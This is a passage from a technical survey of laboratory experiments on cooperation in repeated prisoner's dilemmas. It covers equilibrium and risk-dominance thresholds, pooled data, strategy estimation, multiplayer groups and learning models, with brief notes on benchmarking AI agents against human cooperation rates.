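| g | ℓ | δ | δSPE | δRD | SizeBAD | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
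| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 35 |

The first two games differ only in ℓ. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both, with δ well above the threshold of 0.5, but 40% of people cooperated in one and nobody did in the other. The third game has an even lower equilibrium threshold, but only one person in 20 cooperated. Raising δ to 0.875, which makes cooperation risk dominant, increased cooperation to 30%. Blonski and colleagues report that when their threshold and the equilibrium threshold gave different predictions about a change in the game, behavior matched the prediction from their threshold.

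The samples are small, with 20 people in each of the three games with the largest losses and at most 11 supergames each. The results also do not fit the new criteria exactly. At δ = 0.75, the game with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5 has the same δRD as the game with g = ℓ = 2 and a lower SizeBAD, but people cooperated in it far less. The loss seems to have affected cooperation more than the temptation did, the reverse of the pattern in Dal Bó's matrices at δ = 1/2. Because g and ℓ are multiples of R − P, ℓ = 8 also means that mutual cooperation is worth little compared with what a player risks. Some people may have decided that trying to cooperate was not worthwhile, however likely their partner was to cooperate.

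Ghidoni and Suetens tested the role of uncertainty in another way, by changing the order of moves but not the payoffs. They recruited 540 people in Valencia to play 50 supergames of one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's six games. For two thirds of them, one player moved first in each round and the other saw that move before replying. This does not change δSPE, but the second player no longer has to guess what the partner is doing in that round, and the first player knows this. Once people were experienced, cooperation was about 40 percentage points higher with sequential moves in the games with intermediate incentives to cooperate. With either order of moves, it was low where the incentives were weakest and high where they were strongest. Uncertainty about the partner therefore seems to reduce cooperation. But moving second also spares people from being exploited, so part of the effect could come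 from a dislike of exploitation.

### What the simplification leaves out

Ghidoni and Suetens note that reducing the game to Grim and Always Defect is meant to measure strategic uncertainty, not to describe how people play. It would be a poor description, because when Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which of six strategies experienced players were using, Grim's share was not statistically significant in any game. Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat together accounted for 80% of the data. Tit-for-Tat could replace Grim in the calculation, so this finding alone does not invalidate the thresholds.

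A more serious challenge comes from strategies outside the six. In a revised version of his paper, Breitmoser (2013) examined about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments, including both of those from 2011. On average, people cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection and 30% after a round in which only one player had cooperated. It made almost no difference which player that was, whereas a Tit-for-Tat player would cooperate only if the other player had. Breitmoser calls this pattern Semi-Grim. He proved that δ must be at least δRD for such strategies to form an equilibrium that is robust to small errors in payoffs and to players forgetting what happened. So the threshold may predict cooperation well for a reason that does not involve Grim, Always Defect or a belief of 50-50.

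Mistakes also change the comparison. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) studies populations where many strategies compete and players sometimes err. Grim can then have a small basin of attraction because it never forgives, while Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has a large one under certain conditions. In an experiment where the computer sometimes changed players' moves, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found no support for the idea that cooperation depends on whether Tit-for-Tat is risk dominant. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues revisited that experiment in *It's Payback Time* (2022) using a different cooperative strategy and reached a different conclusion. Researchers who apply the risk-dominance criterion to noisy games therefore have to specify which cooperative strategy it refers to.

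The belief of 50-50 is a convention as well. Harsanyi and Selten's definition supplies it, and neither 2011 experiment measured what players believed. For a general belief p, the condition for cooperating is

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + [(1 − p)/p]ℓ.

The loss has the same weight as the temptation only if p = 1/2. A player who thinks the partner is twice as likely to play Grim as Always Defect should give the loss half the weight of the temptation. Blonski and colleagues' fifth axiom is therefore the 50-50 assumption in another form, so although both approaches arrive at δRD, they are not independent evidence for it.

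Experienced players had little reason to hold such a belief. Late in the sessions, they could expect almost every partner to cooperate when R = 48 and δ = 0.75, and almost none to when R = 32 and δ = 0.5. A 50-50 guess was fair in the first supergame, when between 34% and 57% of people cooperated.

The convention matters little for the six games, because none has a SizeBAD between 0.38 and 0.72, so any belief in that range puts the same three games in the top class. It matters more for Blonski and colleagues' game with g = 0.5, ℓ = 3.5 and δ = 0.75. That game's SizeBAD is 0.58, so cooperation is not risk dominant, but a player who was 60% sure that the partner would cooperate would do better to cooperate. Talking beforehand could easily make players that confident. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, therefore derives a different critical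 value of δ for players who can communicate before they choose their strategies.

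## 2018: what the pooled experiments show

The experiments of 2005 and 2011 each covered only a few games, and some of the most informative games had just 20 players. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore pooled the raw data from many experiments for a survey published in 2018. The figures below come from the survey's March 2016 draft. The pooled data let them check whether a result holds across laboratories, instructions and payoffs, and how it changes as players gain experience.

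### The data

The pool contains 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, from 141 sessions and 15 papers. These people played 32 treatments, or combinations of δ, g and ℓ, with δ between 0 and 0.95. Dal Bó and Fréchette included every economics experiment they knew of that met these conditions:

- The stage game is a prisoner's dilemma with two moves and fixed payoffs.
- Players see each other's past moves without error.
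- Players either meet once or face a constant chance of another round.
- Pairs stay together for a whole supergame.
- The paper came out before 2014 or is one of their own.
- They could obtain the data.

Where people played several games in one session, the pooled data include only the choices made before the first change of game, so that experience of one game could not affect the results for another. This rule excludes the sharpest earlier test of the equilibrium threshold, Dal Bó's comparison of two payoff matrices at δ = 1/2, because his subjects always played the games with that δ second.

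Most of the results concern round 1 of each supergame. Later rounds are harder to compare because supergames vary in length and choices depend on what the partner has already done. Looking only at round 1 seems to lose little information. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analyzed the pool's repeated games together with those from four later papers, 161 sessions in all. The two players' moves in round 1 explained 58% of the variation in how much people cooperated during the rest of a supergame. Adding the payoffs and δ explained less than one percentage point more.

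### Cooperation in the three classes of game

The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in round 1 of their first, seventh and fifteenth supergames.

| Cooperation is | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The rows overlap. Every game where cooperation is not an equilibrium is also counted among those where it is not risk dominant, and every game where it is risk dominant is also counted among those where it is an equilibrium. The columns cover different sets of people, because all 32 treatments lasted for at least seven supergames but only 14, with 1,030 people, reached the fifteenth.

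Following those 1,030 people from the start avoids the second problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette give their results in robustness tables, with percentages precise enough to work out a separate figure for each of the three classes.

| Cooperation is | People | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 144 | 44 | 22 | 17 |
| an equilibrium, not risk dominant | 220 | 43 | 24 | 23 |
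| an equilibrium and risk dominant | 666 | 56 | 54 | 63 |

Cooperation fell throughout in games where it was not an equilibrium. The apparent rise from 14% to 17% in the larger table comes from the change in who was playing.

In the first supergame, cooperation was only 11 percentage points higher in games where it was risk dominant than in games where it was not an equilibrium. By the fifteenth supergame, the gap was 46 points. About four fifths of the increase came from cooperation falling where it was not an equilibrium, and the rest came from cooperation rising where it was risk dominant.

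When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the cooperation rate changed across supergames in almost the same way as when it was not an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is about as rare in these games as in one-shot games. That is roughly right, though a small difference may remain. By the fifteenth supergame, the cooperation rates in the two types of repeated game differed by 6 percentage points, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found a similar difference in their larger collection. Over all rounds in that collection, people cooperated 10.5% of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6% where it was risk dominant.

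Of the 795 people in the pool who played a game where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 681 played one-shot games, so comparing the 795 with everyone else mostly compares one-shot games with repeated ones. People might cooperate more in any repeated game, whether or not cooperation is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's figures avoid this problem because they exclude one-shot games, and cooperation was still rare in the 20 sessions where δ was below the equilibrium threshold.

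### Differences within a class

Cooperation rates vary a great deal between treatments of the same class. These are the lowest and highest percentages for round 1 of the seventh supergame:

| Cooperation is | Treatments | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 8 | 5 | 42 |
| an equilibrium, not risk dominant | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| an equilibrium and risk dominant | 19 | 30 | 87 |

The 42% comes from a one-shot game with a temptation of 0.33 and a loss of 0.11, where players gained very little by defecting. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.9, 87% of people cooperated.

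The pooled experiments include the running example's payoffs, with R = 32, at four values of δ, so they show how cooperation changes as δ crosses both thresholds.

| δ | Mutual cooperation is | SizeBAD | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 1 | 15 |
| 0.75 | an equilibrium, not risk dominant | 0.81 | 20 |
| 0.9 | an equilibrium and risk dominant | 0.22 | 30 |
| 0.95 | an equilibrium and risk dominant | 0.10 | 60 |

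Cooperation rose by 5 points when δ crossed the equilibrium threshold and by 10 points when it crossed the risk-dominance threshold. It rose most, by 30 points, after δ had passed both, although only 36 people played at δ = 0.95.

The same pattern appears across the 19 risk-dominant treatments. In the seven with a SizeBAD below 0.17, between 59% and 87% of people cooperated. In the other twelve, where SizeBAD was between 0.19 and 0.38, 30% to 57% did. So cooperation became common only when a player needed very little confidence in the partner. However, the dividing line of 0.17 comes from inspecting these results, and it might fall elsewhere in new experiments.

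A regression on 45,991 round-1 choices also suggests that cooperation rises gradually. Risk dominance raises the chance of cooperating by about 40 percentage points, minus 9.7 points for every 0.1 of SizeBAD. The net effect is close to zero when SizeBAD is 0.4 and about 30 points when it is 0.1, with no jump at the threshold. With these factors included, whether cooperation was an equilibrium made no statistically significant difference.

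SizeBAD may not be the best measure of the incentive to cooperate. Another candidate is δ − δRD, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. Because of the games experimenters chose, the two measures have a correlation of −0.92 in the pooled data, and a game that favors cooperation on one almost always favors it on the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette ruled out a third measure, the distance between δ and the equilibrium threshold, which ignores ℓ. They preferred SizeBAD to δ − δRD for its theoretical properties but wrote that the data could not reliably show which predicts better. Later studies took up that question.

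Sessions of similar games can also turn out very differently. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report the spread of average cooperation over whole sessions:

| Game | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below δSPE | 3 | 14 | 26 |
| δ between δSPE and δRD | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| δ above δRD by up to 0.15 | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| δ above δRD by 0.15 to 0.3 | 30 | 55 | 74 |
| δ above δRD by more than 0.3 | 44 | 65 | 83 |

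Cooperation rates vary most just above the risk-dominance threshold. The 2018 paper warns against relying on a few sessions there, since chance differences in early partners and supergame lengths could lead similar groups to different levels of cooperation.

### Results without the authors' own papers

Papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped write supply 67% of the choices in the pool and 73% of the people. If something about their procedures encouraged people to follow the incentives, the pooled results would reflect it, so Dal Bó and Fréchette repeated the analysis without those papers, which left 653 people and 16 treatments. They also repeated it with each treatment in each paper counted once, however many people took part. The table gives the gap in round-1 cooperation, in percentage points.

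| | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium minus not an equilibrium** | | | |
| All papers | 17 | 35 | 36 |
| Other authors' papers only | 10 | 24 | 38 |
| One observation per treatment and paper | 11 | 26 | 32 |
| **Risk dominant minus not risk dominant** | | | |
| All papers | 19 | 40 | 43 |
| Other authors' papers only | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| One observation per treatment and paper | 13 | 34 | 39 |

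Both gaps remain, and in every version they are at least twice as large in the seventh supergame as in the first. This supports risk dominance better than it supports the equilibrium condition. In the other authors' papers, only 67 people played a game where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Only 14 of them reached the fifteenth supergame, all in one session of one-shot games, and three of those cooperated. The risk-dominance comparison draws on 175 people in games where cooperation was not risk dominant.

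The evidence that SizeBAD matters mostly in risk-dominant games is weaker. In the full data for the seventh supergame, a 0.1 fall in SizeBAD raised cooperation by about 9 points in risk-dominant games and 4 points in other games, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. When Dal Bó and Fréchette compared only treatments from the same paper, the difference disappeared.

### The effect of experience on the response to δ

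To compare the pool with the 1978 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation depends on g, ℓ and δ and then applied the estimates to Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. They used a probit model, which adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability with the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ. For the fifteenth supergame, the estimated chance of cooperating in round 1 is

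Φ(−0.710 − 0.391g − 0.361ℓ + 2.186δ).

With g = ℓ = 0.5, this gives 20% at δ = 0.105 and 81% at δ = 0.895. In the first supergame the weight on δ is 0.439, so the prediction rises only from 49% to 62%.

| Predicted cooperation (%) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's actual results | 19.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 17.4 |
| Supergame 1 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 62.2 | 13.6 |
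| Supergame 7 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 68.9 | 39.1 |
| Supergame 15 | 19.6 | 50.3 | 80.8 | 61.2 |

The weak effect of δ in 1978 is therefore roughly what we would expect from first-time players. An AI agent that plays a single supergame is easier to compare with people's first-supergame rates than with experienced players' rates.

The increase between the first and seventh supergames is robust. The predicted rise in the seventh is between 33 and 39 points in all of Dal Bó and Fréchette's alternative analyses. The predicted rise of 61 points in the fifteenth is much less certain. It falls to 43 when each treatment in each paper counts once, and to 13 when Dal Bó and Fréchette leave out their own papers. The estimate of 13 is based on six treatments, which are probably too few for this model, because it implies that 72% of people would cooperate at δ = 0.105, which is hard to believe. No treatment in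 the pool has a δ between 0 and 0.5, so every prediction for δ = 0.105 is an interpolation.

Experienced players also kept cooperating beyond round 1. δ still affected how often both players cooperated in the final round of a supergame.

Two effects of past experience from the 2011 experiment also appear in the pooled data. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round with a new partner, usually a different person, if their previous partner had opened with cooperation. They were 6 points more likely to do so if the previous supergame had lasted 15 rounds rather than five. The effect of length is puzzling, because Dal Bó had found in 2005 that most people already knew how long to expect a game to last. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the minority who did not know may be responsible, or that people learn from a long supergame how much cooperation can earn.

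Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared what people earned after each opening move. When δ was below the risk-dominance threshold, those who opened with defection earned more in all but one session, and round-1 cooperation declined. When δ was just above the threshold, people earned about the same on average with either move, and cooperation stayed near 50%. Cooperation rose over the session only when δ exceeded the threshold by more than 0.15. People who repeat whatever has earned them more would produce this pattern without calculating any threshold.

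Individual differences also persisted. Subjects who cooperated in the first round of a session were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in later supergames, after controlling for the game and their experience in the previous supergame.

In the 2011 design, people could meet the same partner again in a later supergame, so they might have cooperated to build a reputation. The pooled data help with this doubt because the experiments matched partners in different ways. Some paired people at random each time, some never paired the same two people twice, and some also prevented a person's choices from affecting later partners indirectly. Round-1 cooperation did not differ significantly between these methods. When the authors' own papers are excluded, it was higher under the last of these methods, the strictest, where reputation-building would be expected to make it lower.

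### Inferring strategies from choices

Researchers also want to know which strategies people use, because cooperation rates could fit the theory even if people's behavior contradicted it. For example, people might cooperate more at a higher δ but never punish defection. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish two ways to identify strategies. Researchers can ask people to submit a strategy or infer it from their moves.

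Inference is difficult because a supergame reveals only one of the many histories that a strategy covers, and the cooperative strategies look alike until somebody defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 paper introduced what became the usual solution, the strategy frequency estimation method. A researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each person uses one of them in every supergame but occasionally makes a mistake, with probability ε. If a strategy matches m of a person's n choices, given how the partner played, the probability of those choices under that strategy is

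(1 − ε)ᵐ εⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Since the researcher does not know which strategy the person uses, the method averages this probability over the candidate strategies, weighting each by its share of the population. It then finds the shares and the value of ε that make the full set of everyone's choices most likely.

Suppose someone plays two supergames of four rounds. In the first, both players always cooperate. In the second, the partner defects only in round 2, and the person defects only in round 3. Tit-for-Tat matches all eight of the person's choices. Grim matches seven, because it would also have defected in round 4, and Always Cooperate matches seven, because it would not have defected at all. If ε is 0.05, the probability of the eight choices is 0.66 under Tit-for-Tat and 0.035 under either of the others. All three strategies fit the first supergame equally well, so the second determines which strategy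 we attribute to the person in both.

The method has passed two tests. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues applied it to simulated players and recovered the strategies they had programmed. In a later experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people submit strategies and make choices round by round, and the estimates from the choices agreed with the submitted strategies. But the results depend on which strategies researchers include as candidates. If they leave out a popular strategy, the method assigns most of its share to the candidate that resembles it most. The method also assumes that people have stopped changing strategies, so researchers usually apply it to the later part of a session.

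The next table gives the estimated share of each strategy, in percent, for 17 sets of results. "Inferred" shares come from the estimation method, and "submitted" shares come from strategies that people chose directly. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. Rows add up to less than 100 where people also used other strategies.

| δ | g | ℓ | Source | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-Tat | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Always Cooperate |
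|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not an equilibrium** | | | | | | | | |
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | inferred | 91 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | submitted | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| **An equilibrium, not risk dominant** | | | | | | | | |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | inferred | 76 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | inferred | 64 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | inferred | 66 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
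| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | submitted | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| **An equilibrium and risk dominant** | | | | | | | | |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | inferred | 49 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | submitted | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | inferred | 30 | 21 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 | inferred | 11 | 4 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | inferred | 14 | 32 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | inferred | 0 | 2 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
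| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | submitted | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.875 | 2 | 2 | inferred | 18 | 43 | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | inferred | 6 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | submitted | 14 | 17 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | submitted | 22 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Always Defect, Grim and Tit-for-Tat together account for more than half of play in 15 of the 17 rows and at least 70% in 11. Always Defect's share is between 47% and 91% in rows where cooperation is not risk dominant, and below 50% in rows where it is. Always Cooperate is rare in all but one row, so most people who cooperate also punish defection. Tit-for-Tat is among the most common strategies, however, so they do not always punish in the way subgame perfection requires. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which did very well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, never has a sizable share.

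The split between Grim and Tit-for-Tat is less reliable than their total. For the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, Grim's share is 2% when inferred from people's choices and 35% when people submit their strategies. The two figures come from different people, and asking for a complete plan may change what people choose. The two strategies are also hard to tell apart because they differ only when a partner returns to cooperation after a defection.

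Strategy estimates from recent work with AI opponents have the same difficulty, because they depend on a small number of defections when both sides mostly cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos applied the method, with six candidate strategies, to people playing against a language model. When people could exchange messages only before a supergame, the estimated share of Grim was 56%. When they could exchange messages repeatedly, it was 43 percentage points lower, and the estimated share of Always Cooperate was 40%.

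Breitmoser disputes this approach because people who play Semi-Grim randomize after round 1 instead of following a fixed rule. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply with a count that requires no estimation and excludes each person's first four supergames. One of the five strategies in the table matches every choice a person made in 84% of supergames that lasted more than one round, and in 79% of those that lasted more than two.

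Such matches are easier to achieve than they may seem, because most supergames are short and most rounds repeat the one before. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that predicting people would repeat their last move was right 84.6% of the time. A mixture of 11 fixed strategies, with shares estimated separately for each treatment, was right 88.2% of the time. A model in which everyone learns how to open and then plays Semi-Grim, with the same six parameters in every treatment, was right 87.6% of the time. A mixture of three randomizing types, also estimated for each treatment, fitted the choices better than the 11 fixed strategies. They note that when Romero and Rosokha allowed people to submit strategies that randomize, most people did so, though less as they gained experience.

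## Later tests of what predicts human cooperation

In the pooled data, SizeBAD and δ − δRD ranked the games almost identically, so researchers could not tell which better measured strategic uncertainty, or be sure that strategic uncertainty caused the differences in cooperation. To address this, later studies added players to the game. Groups playing the same or very similar games also reached quite different levels of cooperation, which later studies tried to explain by simulating how people learn.

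### More players, same equilibrium threshold

Adding players gives each player more people to be unsure about. If the payoffs are chosen so that δSPE stays the same, any effect on cooperation must come from something other than a change in δSPE.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, by Marta Boczoń and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind with 252 students in Pittsburgh. Each student played 20 supergames at δ = 0.75. A cooperator earned $20 in a round if everyone else in the group cooperated, and a defector earned $11 if at least one other player defected. Cooperating always paid X less than defecting, with X set at $9 or $1. On the normalized scale, g and ℓ both equal x = X/9.

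Suppose the others play either Grim or Always Defect, and Q is the probability that all of them play Grim. Playing Grim costs x in round 1 and brings an expected δ/(1 − δ) afterwards if everyone else plays it too. It is worthwhile if

Q ≥ x(1 − δ)/δ.

If each of the N − 1 others independently plays Grim with probability p, then Q is p multiplied by itself N − 1 times, and SizeBAD is

[x(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1)).

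This rises with N. If a player instead expects all the others to make the same choice, Q is p regardless of the number of players. Boczoń and colleagues chose their games to separate these two possibilities. They also used the pooled two-player data to predict how much cooperation each value of SizeBAD should produce. The table shows results from the last five supergames, with the predictions for independent choices in brackets.

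| Players | X | SizeBAD, independent choices | SizeBAD, identical choices | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Cooperation in later rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3 (50) | 45.0 (37) |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79.2 (50) | 40.9 (37) |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 35.7 (24) | 18.5 (16) |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5 (24) | 0.6 (16) |

With X = $9, going from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation, although δSPE was 0.5 in both games. With X = $1, going from four players to ten cut cooperation by more than half. Participants therefore seem to have treated the other players' choices as largely independent of one another.

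In later rounds, SizeBAD also predicted cooperation levels fairly well, except in the four-player game with X = $9. Groups in that game had almost no chance to learn that cooperation could work, because full cooperation occurred in only one of 1,145 group-rounds. SizeBAD did worse in round 1. It treats the first two games in the table as equivalent, but their cooperation rates differed by 29 percentage points in that round. One reason may be that trying to cooperate costs little when X is $1.

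The other index, δ − δRD, predicts cooperation no better. Setting p = 1/2 in the condition above gives a δRD for multiplayer games, and the index is then 0.08, 0.28, −0.23 and −0.14 for the four games in the order of the table. It correctly predicts more round-1 cooperation in the second game than in the first, but wrongly predicts less in the third than in the fourth.

Letting players talk tests more directly whether people fail to cooperate because they doubt the others will. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat before each supergame in the game with X = $9, where cooperation was comfortably an equilibrium but its rate without chat had been close to zero. Nearly everyone then opened with cooperation, and the rate in later rounds was about 80%. When δ was only 0.5, exactly at δSPE, cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Chat still led 30% to open with cooperation, but the rate in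 later rounds was 4.4%. Chat may also make people feel closer to each other, so reduced doubt may not explain the whole effect. Andres found that cooperation followed his threshold for games with communication when the usual thresholds predicted something else.

Another variant required only two of four players to cooperate, so each player would prefer to let others do it. At X = $9, SizeBAD is 1, because defecting is better whatever a player believes. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36% for pairs, in which both players had to cooperate, as the index predicts. But groups that needed all four players to cooperate never succeeded in the late supergames, even though their SizeBAD was lower, at 0.69.

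### Groups of two to nine

*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) compared more group sizes and made payoffs depend on the share of the other players who cooperated. Group size did not affect a player's payoff when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected, or when that player alone did something different, which kept δSPE constant. In the main experiment, 72 people played 21 supergames in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could change their move at any moment, and a supergame lasted a minute on average.

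Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience, but groups of four or more did not, and they rarely reached full cooperation.

The direction fits strategic uncertainty, but the levels of SizeBAD are harder to interpret. With g = ℓ = 1, Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculate a SizeBAD of 0.002 for pairs, 0.12 for groups of four and 0.45 for groups of nine, so cooperation was risk dominant in all of them. They count each tenth of a second as a round, which makes δ 0.998. If people need a full second to react, δ is about 0.983, and SizeBAD rises to 0.26 for groups of four and 0.60 for groups of nine, where cooperation is no longer risk dominant. SizeBAD is therefore hard to compare between this experiment and those with separate rounds.

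The experiment also included two games with the same δRD, one with g = 1 and ℓ = 2 and the other with g = 2 and ℓ = 1. SizeBAD is higher in the game with the larger loss (ℓ = 2), so it predicts less cooperation there. But at every group size, people cooperated slightly less in the game with the larger temptation (g = 2). The average gap was about 3 points and could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the difference between Dal Bó's two matrices at δ = 1/2.

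Another 70 people played the same games with a slider that let them cooperate partially. When g = ℓ, the slider changes neither δSPE nor SizeBAD, yet cooperation was far lower with it. The options players have for cooperating evidently affect how much they cooperate in ways that neither measure captures.

### A model of learning

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder asked how well one could predict cooperation in a two-player experiment before anyone had played it. Their learning model has six parameters.

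1. **Opening move.** A player cooperates in round 1 of a supergame with probability 1/(1 + exp[−(α + β(δ − δRD) + e)]). The term e stands for the player's experience and starts at zero.
2. **Learning.** After each supergame, the model multiplies the player's total normalized payoff by λ. It adds the result to e if the player opened with cooperation and subtracts it if the player opened with defection.
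3. **Later rounds.** Players use Breitmoser's Semi-Grim pattern. The estimated chance of cooperating is 99.5% if both players cooperated in the previous round, 35.5% if one did and 1.2% if neither did, whatever the game or the player's experience.

The other estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. In a game with g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, which is exactly at δRD, the model predicts that a new player opens with cooperation 43.3% of the time. If both players cooperate for five rounds, the player earns 5, e rises to 0.91, and the chance of opening with cooperation next time is 65.6%. If the player instead defects while the other cooperates in round 1, and both then defect for four rounds, the player earns 3 and the chance falls to 30.6%.

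Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted each session by simulating groups of such players, with parameters estimated from other sessions. The only information they used about the predicted session was its game and the number and length of its supergames. They compared these predictions with those from simpler formulas and from machine-learning methods that could use the payoffs, δ, δ − δRD and the supergame lengths. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in a session's average cooperation rate, in percentage points. For the last column, they divided the games into five bands by δSPE and δ − δRD, and predicted each band using only the other four.

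| Prediction method | Familiar kinds of game | Unfamiliar kinds of game |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Linear formula using g, ℓ and δ | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Linear formula using δ − δRD | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

A single index provides most of the achievable accuracy in predicting cooperation. The learning model predicts significantly better than the formula using δ − δRD, but its advantage over machine learning in familiar games could be due to chance. Its advantage is clearer in unfamiliar games, where one machine-learning method has an error of 21 points.

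Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's predictions were slightly less accurate when they used SizeBAD instead of δ − δRD. This is only weak evidence about which index better describes what players are unsure about.

The model may explain why both indices predict cooperation. The game has only a weak direct effect on opening moves. Raising δ − δRD from 0 to 0.3 increases cooperation in the first supergame from 43% to 53%. By the last supergame, learning accounts for about 88% of the predicted variation between games. Close to half of new players cooperate, so when SizeBAD is well below that share, cooperation tends to earn more than defection, and players repeat it. On this account, the 50-50 assumption behind risk dominance is useful because it roughly describes how new groups play, even if no player reasons that way.

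Learning can also explain why similar groups diverge. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated the six games of the running example for 10,000 supergames, with groups of 14 players.

| δ | R | Median cooperation (%) | Middle 90% of groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 40 | 0 to 79 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 6 | 0 to 38 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 51 | 18 to 83 |
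| 0.75 | 48 | 80 | 54 to 100 |

All these simulated players use the same learning rule, so groups differ only through chance in opening moves, pairings and supergame lengths. For R = 48 and δ = 0.5, the range narrows to 44–49% when a group has 1,000 players and every supergame has its expected length. Real people also differ in how much they care about their partner's earnings, but variation between sessions is not by itself evidence of that. Allowing two types of player in the model barely improved its predictions.

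### How exact the human benchmark is

A predicted cooperation rate for a two-player game is typically off by about 12 percentage points if experimenters have studied similar games, and by 13 to 16 points if they have not. If the errors are roughly normal, a prediction with a typical error of 12 points will be off by more than 23 points in about one session in 20. These errors are for the average of a whole session of about 16 people, and individuals vary much more.

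A better formula would probably not reduce the error much, because the variation between sessions of the same game is as large as the learning model's error. Sessions of the same game have a standard deviation of about 12 points in their first halves and 14 in their second halves. With a standard deviation of 12, this variation alone gives the difference between single sessions of two games a standard deviation of 17 points. Running three sessions of each game reduces it to 10.

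The best-established comparison is between games with δ below δRD and games with δ more than 0.15 above it, played by experienced pairs who see each other's moves without error. Session averages of cooperation hardly overlap between these two groups. Raising δ above δSPE but not above δRD makes little difference.

It is also unclear how cooperation differs between games with the same δ and δRD but different mixes of temptation (g) and loss (ℓ). The learning model predicts that raising g and lowering ℓ by the same amount reduces cooperation when δ is far above δRD and increases it when δ is close to δRD, but there are too few experiments to test this.

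The learning model predicts that cooperation in people's first supergame rises by 10 points as δ − δRD increases from 0 to 0.3, which is less than the usual difference between two sessions of the same game.

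## Telling calculation from kindness in human players

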